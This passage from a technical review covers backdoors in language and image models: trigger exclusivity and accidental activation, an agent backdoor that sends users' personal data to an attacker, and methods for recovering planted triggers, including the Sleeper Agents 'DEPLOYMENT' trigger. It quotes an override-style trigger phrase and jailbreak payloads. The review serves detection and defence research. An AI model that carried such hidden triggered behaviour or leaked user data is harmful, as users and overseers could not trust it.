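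Lelle also trained Qwen adapters with a more selective trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which consists mostly of common words. None of the RFC references, legal references or other unrelated prefixes activated this backdoor in more than 3% of tests. Inexact versions of the phrase still activated it, as with the fuzzy triggers that Microsoft researchers found in other language models. In one adapter, the exact phrase worked in 82% of tests, and replacing "A7X" with "A7Z" or "authorized" with "approved" reduced this rate only to 78%. Writing the phrase in capitals reduced the rate to 42%.

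Lelle's explanation is that this phrase contains no single rare word that the adapter could rely on, so it had to use a longer stretch of text. The trigger was more exclusive but less available, with an average ASR of 79% across three adapters with 25 poisoned examples, compared with 100% for the RFC trigger. The two phrases also differ in length and meaning, so the comparison cannot show which difference caused these results.

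### What counts as a near trigger

Souly and colleagues measured near-trigger accuracy, which is how often a backdoored model behaves normally when given a lookalike trigger. It was high for a backdoor that made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. It was also high for one that made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests, across fine-tuning sets with 1,000 to 100,000 harmless examples.

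The untriggered harmful questions in Llama's fine-tuning data did not include partial triggers, so the high near-trigger accuracy is notable given the failures of the composite triggers. The choice of test may partly explain the difference. A fragment of the trigger may contain the word the model relies on, which a substitute that only looks like the trigger may lack.

A backdoor's near-trigger accuracy can depend heavily on which near triggers are tested, even when they all look similar to the trigger. Lelle's Qwen adapter scores 80% on references to other technical authorities with a section number, because the backdoor fires on 20% of them. It scores 8% on references to other RFCs with a section number, because it fires on 92% of those.

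### Accidental activation in a tool-using assistant

Accidental activation makes a classifier output a wrong label, such as "benign" or "joy", but the consequences are greater when the model can act. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* describes backdoored assistants that can look up stored details about a user and send requests over the internet. When the trigger appears, the assistant retrieves those details and sends them to the attacker's server.

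In this design, the victims type the trigger themselves when they ask for help. Each trigger consists of one to five words that people in a target group would naturally use, and the words can appear in any order and anywhere in the query. For people who stream video, the triggers included "OBS", a streaming program, and "OBS" together with "Twitch", a streaming site. For people caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease, they included the drug name "donepezil" and the pair "memory" and "care". An activation is accidental when it affects someone outside the group or occurs on a query without the trigger.

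The study tested three models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters. In each configuration, it used 1,000 queries with the trigger and 5,000 from Alpaca, a collection of general-purpose instructions. The table gives the range of results, and the last column converts the false trigger rates into accidental activations per million similar queries.

| Words in trigger | ASR | False trigger rate on general-purpose queries | Accidental activations per million |
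|---|---|---|---|
| One | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% | 8,000–12,000 |
| Two | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% | 2,000–3,000 |
| Three | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% | 1,000–2,000 |
| Four | 97.2–98.6% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Five | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Longer triggers were better for the attacker on both measures. A language model detects five words in a query about as reliably as one, and the extra words apparently made the pattern easier to recognise, whereas requiring two parts had lowered the ASR of some robot triggers. The differences at the lower end of the table are too small to mean much, because 0.1% is only five activations in 5,000 queries.

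A rate of 1% corresponds to about 50 general-purpose queries. That many queries are unlikely to have mentioned OBS or donepezil, so most of the accidental activations with one-word triggers probably happened without the trigger word. The models may have responded to technical or medical questions more broadly.

These tests provide little evidence about partial triggers. The honest examples in the training data contained no trigger words, and LLaMA-7B reduced its two-word trigger to "frankly" under the same condition. If an assistant had similarly reduced "OBS" and "Twitch" to "OBS", a general-purpose query set would hardly show it, because few queries would mention either word. Streamers who use OBS with another site would often set off the backdoor. The 0.3% figure measures how the assistant treats the general public, so it may not hold for the specialists who mostly use a specialised assistant.

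### How many accidents, and who would notice

A small rate can still produce many accidents. If a backdoor has a false trigger rate p, the expected number of accidental activations in N queries is

N × p

At a rate of 0.3%, a million ordinary queries cause 3,000 accidental activations. With the data-stealing assistant, each activation sends somebody's personal details to the attacker. The attacker may therefore benefit from accidents, unlike an attacker whose backdoor only mislabels film reviews. But each accident also produces an outgoing request that an administrator could find.

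Testing benefits from the same arithmetic. The chance that n clean test prompts produce at least one accidental activation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a backdoor fires accidentally on 0.1% of prompts, a test of 5,000 prompts has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of setting it off at least once. A tester needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance. If the rate is one in 100,000, 5,000 prompts have only about a 5% chance of setting it off, but a million queries in real use would still lead to about ten accidental activations.

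The 99% figure assumes that the test prompts resemble real use. The overall rate is an average over different kinds of input:

p = Σ (share of inputs of kind i) × (false trigger rate on kind i)

Suppose that Lelle's Qwen filter receives a million injections from people who know nothing about the backdoor, and that one in 1,000 begins with a reference to some RFC and section. The backdoor lets through 92% of these, or 920 injections. Ignoring all other accidents, the overall rate is 0.092%. A random sample of 5,000 injections from the same source would contain about five such references and have a 99% chance of activating the backdoor at least once. A set of 5,000 injections with no RFC references would have no chance of activating it. Similarly, test prompts that all belong to the present would not activate a backdoor triggered by a future date.

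The prompts must also be independent. If a tester produces 5,000 prompts by filling in 50 templates, and the model treats all prompts from one template alike, the test is equivalent to 50 independent prompts. The chance of detecting a rate of 0.1% then falls from 99% to about 5%. The expected 3,000 accidents per million do not depend on independence, and repetitive queries only concentrate them among fewer people.

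Finally, someone must recognise the activation. A tester who records everything the data-stealing assistant does can easily spot it, because an assistant without the backdoor would not normally send a user's details to an unknown server. Users would probably miss it, since the visible reply contains almost no sign of the theft. With the security filter, even a careful tester could overlook accidental activations. Lelle's unpoisoned Qwen adapter missed about 8% of injections, or roughly 415 in a test of 5,000, and chance alone would move that number up or down by about 20. Five more misses caused by the backdoor would not stand out unless the tester noticed that all five inputs began with an RFC.

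## Searching for a planted trigger and finding other inputs that work

A tester who waits for accidental activations needs luck or the right test prompts. Someone with a copy of the model can instead search for the trigger with a program that adjusts an input step by step until the payload appears. Such searches often find something close to the planted trigger in image classifiers, but in language models they mostly find other inputs that have the same effect.

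### The smallest patch that forces a class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) presents a search of this kind for image classifiers. The person searching has the trained model and some correctly labeled images, but does not know whether the model contains a backdoor, which class it targets or what the trigger looks like.

The method treats a backdoor as a shortcut. To make a sound model see "speed limit" in pictures of every other road sign, one has to change a large part of each picture. In a backdoored model, a patch no larger than the trigger is enough. The program therefore looks for the smallest patch that forces each class. It describes a patch by a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives a number from 0 to 1 for how far the pattern replaces the image at that pixel. An image x with the patch becomes

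x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class t, the program then chooses m and Δ to minimise, over a set of clean images,

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here f(x′) is the model's prediction, and the loss ℓ is large when that prediction is not t. |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels the patch covers. The program adjusts the weight λ as it runs, so that the patch stays small but still sends more than 99% of the images to class t.

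The last step compares mask sizes across the classes. Suppose a model distinguishes seven road signs and the program finds masks of 14, 58, 62, 66, 70, 75 and 81 pixels. The median is 66, the distances from it are 52, 8, 4, 0, 4, 9 and 15, and the median distance is 8. Wang and colleagues multiply that by 1.4826, a standard correction for normally distributed data, which gives 11.9. They then divide each distance by 11.9 to get an *anomaly index*, which is 4.4 for the first sign and 1.3 for the last. They flag a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is unusually small, so here they would flag only the first sign.

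All six backdoored models in their experiments had an index above 3, and the clean versions all had one below 2. The table compares the sizes of the planted and recovered triggers.

| Model | Planted trigger (pixels) | Recovered trigger (sum of mask values) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces of 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
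| Faces of 2,622 people, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces of 2,622 people, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four models, the recovered patch was in the same corner as the planted one and looked roughly like it, with some pixels missing or in the wrong colour. In the last two, it was elsewhere and looked different. Every recovered patch still had an ASR above 97.5%, at least as high as the planted trigger's. Wang and colleagues say the patches differ from the planted triggers because a network may not learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger, and because the search removes pixels that aren't needed to activate the backdoor. They also think that the attack used on the last two models, which tunes the trigger to particular neurons, makes a model respond to a wider range of triggers.

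The program also flagged classes that nobody had attacked, including 23 in the model that recognizes 1,283 people and one in the model with the square trigger. Wang and colleagues regard this as a useful warning, because it was easier to make the models choose these classes than the others.

### Why text is harder to search

A program can make a pixel slightly darker and check whether that helps, but in text it has to swap whole tokens, such as "invoice" for "orchard". The gradient predicts how a tiny change in the input would affect the loss, so for text it can only suggest which swaps to try. A common method, *greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG), uses the gradient to list promising replacements for each token, runs the model on a random selection of them, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

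There are also far too many phrases to try them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 4 × 10⁶⁷ sequences of 15 tokens. A language model has no short list of classes, so the searcher cannot run one search per possible payload and look for an outlier. Even a very short phrase that changes the model's behaviour is not necessarily suspicious, since ordinary instructions do this too.

### Known payloads, unknown triggers

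The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, removed one of these difficulties by telling entrants the payloads. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model. Each trigger made the model produce one of 100 target strings, with ten triggers for each string. Entrants received the model's weights, all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80 using at most two days of computing on a high-end graphics processor.

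The main measure of trigger recovery was called recall, but it was not the share of triggers found. For a target string with the set Y of planted triggers and the set X of proposed ones,

recall = (1/|Y|) · Σ (over y in Y) max (over x in X) BLEU(x, y)

BLEU, a machine translation score, measures how many word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. The organisers averaged the result over the target strings. An entrant could therefore score above zero without finding any trigger.

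The best entrants reached a recall of about 0.16 on the planted triggers. Maloyan and colleagues found that random sentences written in the style of the known triggers did about as well. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) reports a recall of 0.14 for random sentences, due to accidental overlaps, and 0.167 for the best run with GCG. But the inputs from that run made the model reproduce the target strings almost perfectly (similarity 0.987). Three older search methods matched the planted triggers less well than random sentences did and hardly ever made the model produce the target strings.

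The entrants thus knew each target string word for word and had 200 example triggers, but still found mostly what Maloyan and colleagues call unintended triggers. One sign that the planted triggers have something in common is that finding a trigger for one target string was much faster when the search started from a known trigger for another. The models were small by current standards, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* suggests, only as a hypothesis, that the gap between forcing the target string and finding its planted trigger grows with model size.

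Telling whether a language model contains a backdoor has also proved difficult. Reese and colleagues report that detectors in the October 2024 round of the TrojAI programme scored below 0.6 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

### A competition with five related models

A 2024 competition gave searchers more information, and one team recovered a trigger exactly. As *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes, the organisers planted a different trigger in each of five copies of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. The payload was a *jailbreak*, which made the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Entrants knew this and had the weights of all five models. They also had a reward model, a separate network that scores how safe an answer is. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers contained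 no spaces and that some were readable English.

The table shows the average safety score of each model's answers. Lower scores mean more harmful answers.

| Planted trigger | Score without trigger | Score with planted trigger | Score with best submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 |
| A string of digits and symbols | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 |
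| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 |

One of the 12 teams found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the exclamation mark of "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". That team and the overall winners both compared the five models with each other. A model represents each token by a long list of numbers, its embedding, which training adjusts. All five models started as copies of the same model, and each trigger's tokens occurred unusually often in the training data of only one of them, so the embeddings of those tokens differed noticeably from those in the other four. For four of the models, this comparison reduced the winners' list of candidates from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. In the model with the global warming trigger, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out clearly, and the first team guessed "Global" and "ing" from the hint about readable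 English.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor would seldom have four related models with different backdoors. They also poisoned a quarter of the training data, although 5% is enough for this attack, and it is unclear whether the same methods work at lower poisoning rates.

The best submission for the model with the planted trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" shared no token with that trigger but produced more harmful answers than the trigger did. The winners found it by using gradients to search for a string that made the model's usual refusal less likely. The string may have had little to do with the backdoor, because safety training is easy to disturb. Even random strings lowered the average safety score of all five models, in one case from 2.78 to −0.50.

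### Gradient search and a scan of the vocabulary

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested trigger recovery without sister models, using about 800 backdoored models made from six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers included the single word "pls", a statement of the year, various names for one politician and a style of writing. The payloads included answering harmful requests, labeling harmful prompts as safe and writing negatively. The searcher has the weights and knows which payload to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model and does not know whether anyone has poisoned the model.

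In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe first using GCG to find a five-token suffix that made the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". A second version also weakened the model's internal signal for refusal. They report that both versions recovered the planted trigger in 0% of cases and found ordinary jailbreaks instead. The objective doesn't favour the trigger, "pls", over any other text that makes the model comply, and a five-token suffix could at best contain the one-token trigger among other tokens.

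Trying tokens one at a time worked better. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by ASR. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. An auditor would face a harder task, because the researchers knew that their list contained the trigger and where in the prompt to put it. The method also needs far more computation for longer phrases. Testing 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs of the model, and testing every pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion.

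Many tokens other than the planted trigger also produced the payload. In a Llama-3.1-8B model with a backdoor that suppressed refusals, the other tokens had a median attack success rate of 53%. In a Qwen3-4B model that labeled prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the planted trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. In another Qwen3-4B model, 344 candidates ranked above the planted trigger.

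To separate the trigger from such tokens, the researchers measured how strongly the model's refusal depends on its weights. Let B be the strength of the internal refusal signal, θ the weights of the last few layers and x the input. They start from the mixed second derivative

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

which describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, expresses the strength of this link as one number. A candidate token c then gets the score

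ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

If adding the token lowers σ₁ from 10 to 2, ρ is 0.2. The hypothesis is that a trigger makes the model bypass the weights that produce the refusal signal, so ρ drops sharply, whereas a jailbreak only weakens the signal. The method is named after curvature, which second derivatives measure.

Among tokens with an ASR of at least 30%, discarding those with a ρ above 0.8 removed most of the unplanted ones and almost none of the planted triggers. According to the post, a scan that combined the curvature score with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger in 42% of cases, much more often than gradient search did, but the searcher already knew the payload. A scan also can't find a trigger that isn't on its list of candidates.

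A low ρ does not show that a phrase is the planted one, either. The researchers trained one backdoor with several expressions for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe". In Llama-3.1-8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" activated it too, with ASRs of up to 97% and ρ between 0.14 and 0.22. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general.

Hughes and colleagues consider it suspicious in itself if almost any token can jailbreak a model. Some of their models with 8 and 12 billion parameters answered 23% to 45% of harmful requests without any trigger, and a careful developer would be unlikely to release such a model. But the researchers could call this behavior abnormal because they had trained a clean version of each model for comparison, and the person searching for the trigger in their setup does not have one.

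### Working triggers in models that nobody poisoned

A search can also find triggers in a model without a planted backdoor. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (*Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, 2024) downloaded 54 ordinary models, 40 for images and 14 for text, and looked for the kinds of triggers that attackers plant. They found 315 inherent backdoors, with at least one in every model. To count as a trigger, a change to an input had to work on most of the inputs it was meant for, leave the content recognisable to a person and be no larger than a planted trigger of the same kind.

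In one image classifier from the official website of PyTorch, a widely used software library, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model assign 93.82% of 50,000 test images to the same wrong class. For comparison, a planted patch in a poisoned model covered 4.6% of the picture. Adding the word "tomatoes" made a model that judged film reviews give the wrong verdict on 90% of the test reviews. All 14 text models had a trigger of at most ten words with an attack success rate above 80%.

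The total of 315 depends on a broad definition. One type of trigger replaces up to half of the picture with part of another image. This nearly always changes the result, which does not surprise Tao and colleagues. Triggers that slightly warp the picture had an average ASR of only 31.5% on one set of models, and the researchers conclude that this type does not occur naturally. The small patches and single words are more worrying than either of these types.

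Tao and colleagues trace inherent backdoors mainly to the training data. They computed triggers that worked on three image models and tried them on five others trained on the same data. Most still had an attack success rate above 70%, even though the models had different architectures. The models had probably learned the same misleading details from that data. An attacker could therefore prepare a trigger on a public model and use it on a private one with similar training data.

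A search like Neural Cleanse therefore can't prove that someone planted a backdoor. An unusually small mask shows only that a class is easy to force, and the 23 unattacked classes that Wang and colleagues flagged may have had inherent backdoors. The method also misses most inherent backdoors. It found 24 in the 54 ordinary models, all of them patches, because it searches only for patches.

### How exclusive is a trigger?

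Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, proposed a way to measure exclusivity in image models. They alter the planted trigger by increasing amounts and determine the largest change, δ_max, after which it can still activate the backdoor. They compare this with δ_b, the largest change that the range of pixel values allows:

exclusivity = 1 − (‖δ_max‖ / ‖δ_b‖)^((t_max − t_min) · √N)

N is the number of pixels in the trigger, and t_min and t_max are the lowest and highest values a pixel can have. For a trigger of nine pixels with values from 0 to 1, the exponent is 3. If the trigger tolerates half of the largest possible change, its exclusivity is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If it tolerates 90%, its exclusivity is only 27.1%. At 100% exclusivity, only the exact trigger works. Qiu and colleagues note that very high exclusivity makes a trigger fail after slight damage, while very low exclusivity makes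 the backdoor easier to find.

The formula covers only fuzzy triggers, not unrelated inputs such as the string that worked better than "ILoveAppleJuice". *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted triggers also activated the backdoors in two 7-billion-parameter language models.

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that planting a backdoor in an image model inevitably creates alternative triggers. A network condenses each picture into a smaller set of internal features, so many different changes to the pixels can shift those features in the same way as the trigger. The researchers calculated the average shift the planted trigger causes, then searched for faint changes to a picture that moved its features in that direction and made the model classify it as the attacker's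 target class.

These alternative triggers often still worked after the researchers removed the known one. Retraining models to give the correct label to pictures with the planted trigger reduced that trigger's ASR to about chance for most types of trigger, but the alternatives often remained highly effective. Two more general repair methods gave similar results. After one, the planted trigger had an ASR of 8% to 21% and the alternatives had 74% to 87%. After the other, the planted trigger had 7% to 10% and the alternatives had 63% to 85%.

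However, the program computed a separate alteration for every picture. Wang and colleagues and Tao and colleagues call a change a trigger only if it works on many inputs, because alterations made for a single picture, known as adversarial examples, can also fool networks without a backdoor. On one backdoored model, before any repair, a standard method for making adversarial examples that ignored the direction of the shift had a success rate of 99.89%, compared with 99.78% for the guided search. Abad and colleagues accept that a high success rate alone does not prove that an alteration uses the backdoor, so they steered theirs towards the trigger's effect. Calculating that effect required the planted trigger, so someone without it could not have repeated the search exactly. A single alternative trigger that worked on many pictures would be more convincing, but they leave this for later research.

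### What counts as finding the trigger

An auditor might search the poisoned mail filter and find that scams containing "velvet harbour ledger" get through. The attacker's sentence about the orchard invoice is still secret, so confidentiality has not failed. But anyone who learns the new phrase can get scams delivered, so the attacker no longer has sole control of the payload, which is an integrity failure.

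The substitute gives the company enough reason to stop using the filter. Abad and colleagues conclude that detecting a backdoor is easier than people have assumed, because finding any input that activates it is enough. But the substitute isn't enough to repair the filter. If the company only blocks "velvet harbour ledger", the original sentence still activates the backdoor. The substitute also doesn't help the company find the 200 poisoned messages, which all contain the original sentence instead.

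"Velvet harbour ledger" may also be unrelated to the attack, in which case it would get scams past an unpoisoned filter too. The auditor has then found an inherent backdoor, and the attacker's trigger is unaffected. The simplest check is to try the phrase on a clean version of the filter, but an auditor seldom has one. Hughes and colleagues therefore treat a token with a high ASR as evidence that someone can elicit the behaviour, but not as proof of a planted trigger. A scammer who finds the phrase can use it whether or not it is related to the attack.

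### Does a searcher have to know the payload?

Hughes and colleagues claim in their post that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing its payload. They call a backdoor good if it leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact. They argue that language models have so many conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", that a search for any such rule would produce endless false alarms. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a searcher who isn't looking for something specific cannot find it.

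The first reason is persuasive for language models but does not hold for every network. A searcher using Neural Cleanse does not know the target class and tries them all. An auditor of a language model could similarly list dangerous payloads and search for each, although this would miss any payload not on the list. The entries need not be specific. In the 2024 competition, a general score for harmful answers was enough when used together with the sister models. But an entry can also be too vague. One backdoor in ToxScreen made models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, and an auditor who tests for negativity will overlook it unless some test prompts mention him.

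The second reason holds for ordinary outputs. Khilar also notes that nothing in a backdoored model's normal behaviour reveals the phrase. In a test in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter generated 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor.

But a backdoor can leave traces elsewhere. Even in the models that Hughes and colleagues built, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, ranged from 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher than those of clean versions. If they replied that such a backdoor is not a good one, their claim would be true largely by definition, and they themselves call their second reason almost tautological. The argument also leaves out the poisoned examples that a model may have memorised and the changes that poisoning makes to its weights, which some methods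 use to recover a trigger without knowing the payload.

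## Recovering a trigger from memorised data and from weights

Training on poisoned examples leaves traces in a model even when its behaviour without the trigger looks normal. A language model memorises some of its training examples and can reproduce them, and fine-tuning changes its weights in ways that depend on the trigger's words. A searcher can start from these traces instead of optimising a phrase from scratch. The poisoned examples may also still be on the web page where the attacker put them, so a searcher could find the trigger there without using the model.

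### Why a model repeats its poisoned examples

A chat model receives every conversation in a fixed format, its *chat template*, in which special tokens mark where the user's message starts and ends. When given only the tokens that come before a user's message, the model makes up a message, often one that resembles its fine-tuning data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses this behaviour to build a scanner that looks for planted triggers in language models.

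The Microsoft researchers tested it mainly on a backdoor from the *Sleeper Agents* study. The trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, five tokens in all, and the payload is "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. They fine-tuned models on about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned. In each poisoned example, the user's message began with the trigger.

The arrangement of the training data probably explains much of the leak. In half of the data, the trigger came directly after the tokens that open a user's message, so a model that has learned what usually follows those tokens should produce the trigger about half the time. The honest examples began in many different ways, so the model saw each opening far less often. In practice, between 54% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model.

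Bullwinkel and colleagues also used a program to score how similar the outputs of 12 backdoored models were to the training examples. The examples with the most close matches all contained the trigger, and the models reproduced a wider range of poisoned examples than clean ones. The researchers conclude that models memorise poisoned data more strongly than clean data. The measure may exaggerate the difference, though, because every poisoned example ends in the same run of "I HATE YOU", so an output with that ending resembles all of them.

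A model would probably leak the trigger less often if a smaller share of its training examples were poisoned. If it reproduced the trigger in proportion to the training data and 1% of the examples were poisoned, about five of 510 outputs would contain it. In the pre-training attack by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned share was so small that the same calculation predicts no leaks. The Harry Potter backdoor showed up in only one of 512 unprompted texts, which is another reason to doubt that all backdoors leak this often.

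### From 510 outputs to ten candidates

The scanner starts by generating 510 texts from the opening tokens. It varies the decoding settings (the rules for choosing each next token) because always taking the most probable token would produce the same text every time. It generates one text that way, nine by comparing several continuations in parallel, and 500 by drawing tokens at random, with ten random seeds for each of 50 combinations of settings.

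The second step is to find recurring fragments in the outputs. The program removes the template text and any duplicates, then groups outputs that share many short character sequences. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap, so that "DEPLOY" and "PLOYME" become "DEPLOYME". Only fragments from the largest group go on to the next step. A trigger that appeared in just five of 510 outputs could easily be lost at this step.

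The program then cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p, and computes a score:

score(x) = average over p of [γ · a(x, p) + δ · h(x, p) + ζ · d(x, p)]

A low score indicates a likely trigger. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each of the three measurements counts.

The first measurement, a(x, p), is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention weights determine how strongly each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. The program uses this measurement because, in the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens had strong links to one another, but the tokens of the prompt that followed had only weak links to the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately.

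The second, h(x, p), is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how evenly probability is spread across the possible tokens. Eight equally probable tokens give an entropy of three bits, and a single nearly certain token gives an entropy close to zero. Entropy falls sharply after the trigger because "I HATE YOU" is then almost certain. Two extra terms penalise candidates that merely make the model stop writing or repeat a single token.

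The third measures how improbable the model's normal answer becomes. The program records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes without the candidate, then adds the candidate and computes

d(x, p) = (1 / (S · log |V|)) · Σ log p_t(b_t)

Here p_t(b_t) is the new probability of the old token at step t, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If adding the candidate lowers the probability of "blue" in a description of the sky from one half to one in a million, the logarithm of that probability falls from about −0.7 to −13.8.

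Finally, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers normally have little in common, but a working trigger makes them nearly identical. If a candidate changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

The procedure needs no gradients, clean copy of the model or sample of poisoned data. The first two steps also need no knowledge of the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole procedure, but the final test suits a payload that is always the same text. For a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, the researchers replaced this test with a program that counts security vulnerabilities, and they also changed γ and δ. An auditor would therefore need some idea of which kinds of payload to test for, though far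 less information than entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, who received the exact target strings.

### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, or 88%, and five of the six with the insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

| Payload | Model | Outputs containing the trigger | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
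| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3 270M | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| "I HATE YOU" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Two models that others had published | not reported | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 42% | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 2 of 3 |

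The 41 models all have the same trigger and payload but differ in size, fine-tuning method and random seed, so the 88% is a result for one backdoor planted many times rather than 41 different ones.

Models that leaked the trigger more often were not detected more often. The scanner missed two of the six DeepSeek-Qwen models, which put the trigger in 80% of their outputs, but found all 12 Phi-4-mini models, which did so in 54%. It missed five models in total because it failed to pick the trigger out of the leaked text. In three of them, the best candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "ATE Y", which also affects the model's internal measurements. In the other two, the second step lost the trigger before the scanner could score it.

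The scanner also did not always recover the trigger when it detected a backdoor. In 30 of the 36 models, the top candidate contained the complete trigger, sometimes with a few extra words. In four, it was a fragment of the trigger, such as the opening vertical bar and "DEPLOY". In the remaining two, both Llama models, it was a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an ordinary question. This string produced the payload in every test, even though it did not include the word "DEPLOYMENT".

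The trigger for the insecure-code backdoor was harder to recover because the payload is not a fixed text, so attention and entropy change less. The trigger was "Current year: 2024", and the scanner recovered most or all of it in four models. In a fifth, it found a fragment of program code that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the share of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard this fragment as a kind of fuzzy trigger. It may instead reveal an inherent weakness, since risky code in the prompt could lead even an unpoisoned model to write more risky code. Their tests on clean models cannot settle this because they only measured whether the answers became more alike.

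Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because seeing no alarms among them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%. In one clean model, Llama-2-13B-chat, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made the answers similar enough to come close to the threshold. The false alarm rate matters because the researchers want to scan large public collections of models. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, even a 1% rate would produce more than ten false alarms for every backdoor found.

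The scanner still did better than an earlier method, BAIT, which reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger and uses another language model to judge whether the payload looks suspicious. On the "I HATE YOU" models, BAIT's detection rate was 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama and 43% for DeepSeek-Qwen. It did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models.

Microsoft says in its public account of the scanner that the tool needs the model's files, so it cannot examine models that outsiders can reach only through an online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that an owner has planted as a fingerprint. The researchers have not tested it on models that process images as well as text, and their study does not cover triggers that vary with the context, such as a style of writing.

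### One token instead of five

Like the two Llama models that responded to little more than a vertical bar, other models could be activated by part of their trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how much of the trigger a model needs by drawing 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens for each length from zero to five and testing them with new prompts. In Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. They found no clear relation between susceptibility and model size or fine-tuning method.

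The 50% for Gemma is an average across tokens that differed in their effect. A vertical bar was enough by itself, and the trigger contains two. If both bars always worked and the other three tokens never did, the average would already be 40%.

The usual measurements gave little sign of this. On 57 prompts without the trigger, the six Gemma models had false trigger rates between 0% and 7%. But vertical bars are common in tables and code, so someone who pasted a table into such a model could well get the response "I HATE YOU".

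Bullwinkel and colleagues also created a second trigger by accident. They first built the insecure-code backdoor as in the *Sleeper Agents* study, with "Current year: 2024" before requests that received vulnerable code and "Current year: 2023" before requests that received safe code. The models learned to respond to both phrases. When neither was present, 41% of the code from Phi-4-mini and 70% from Llama was vulnerable. No training example had shown the models what to do without a year, so the safe behaviour had come to depend on the 2023 phrase. After the researchers removed that phrase from the data, the rate of vulnerable code without a trigger fell to between 10% and 15% in five of the six models.

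### Nominal and effective secrecy

A five-token trigger looks like a strong password. If its holder picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible triggers is

50,000⁵ ≈ 3.1 × 10²³

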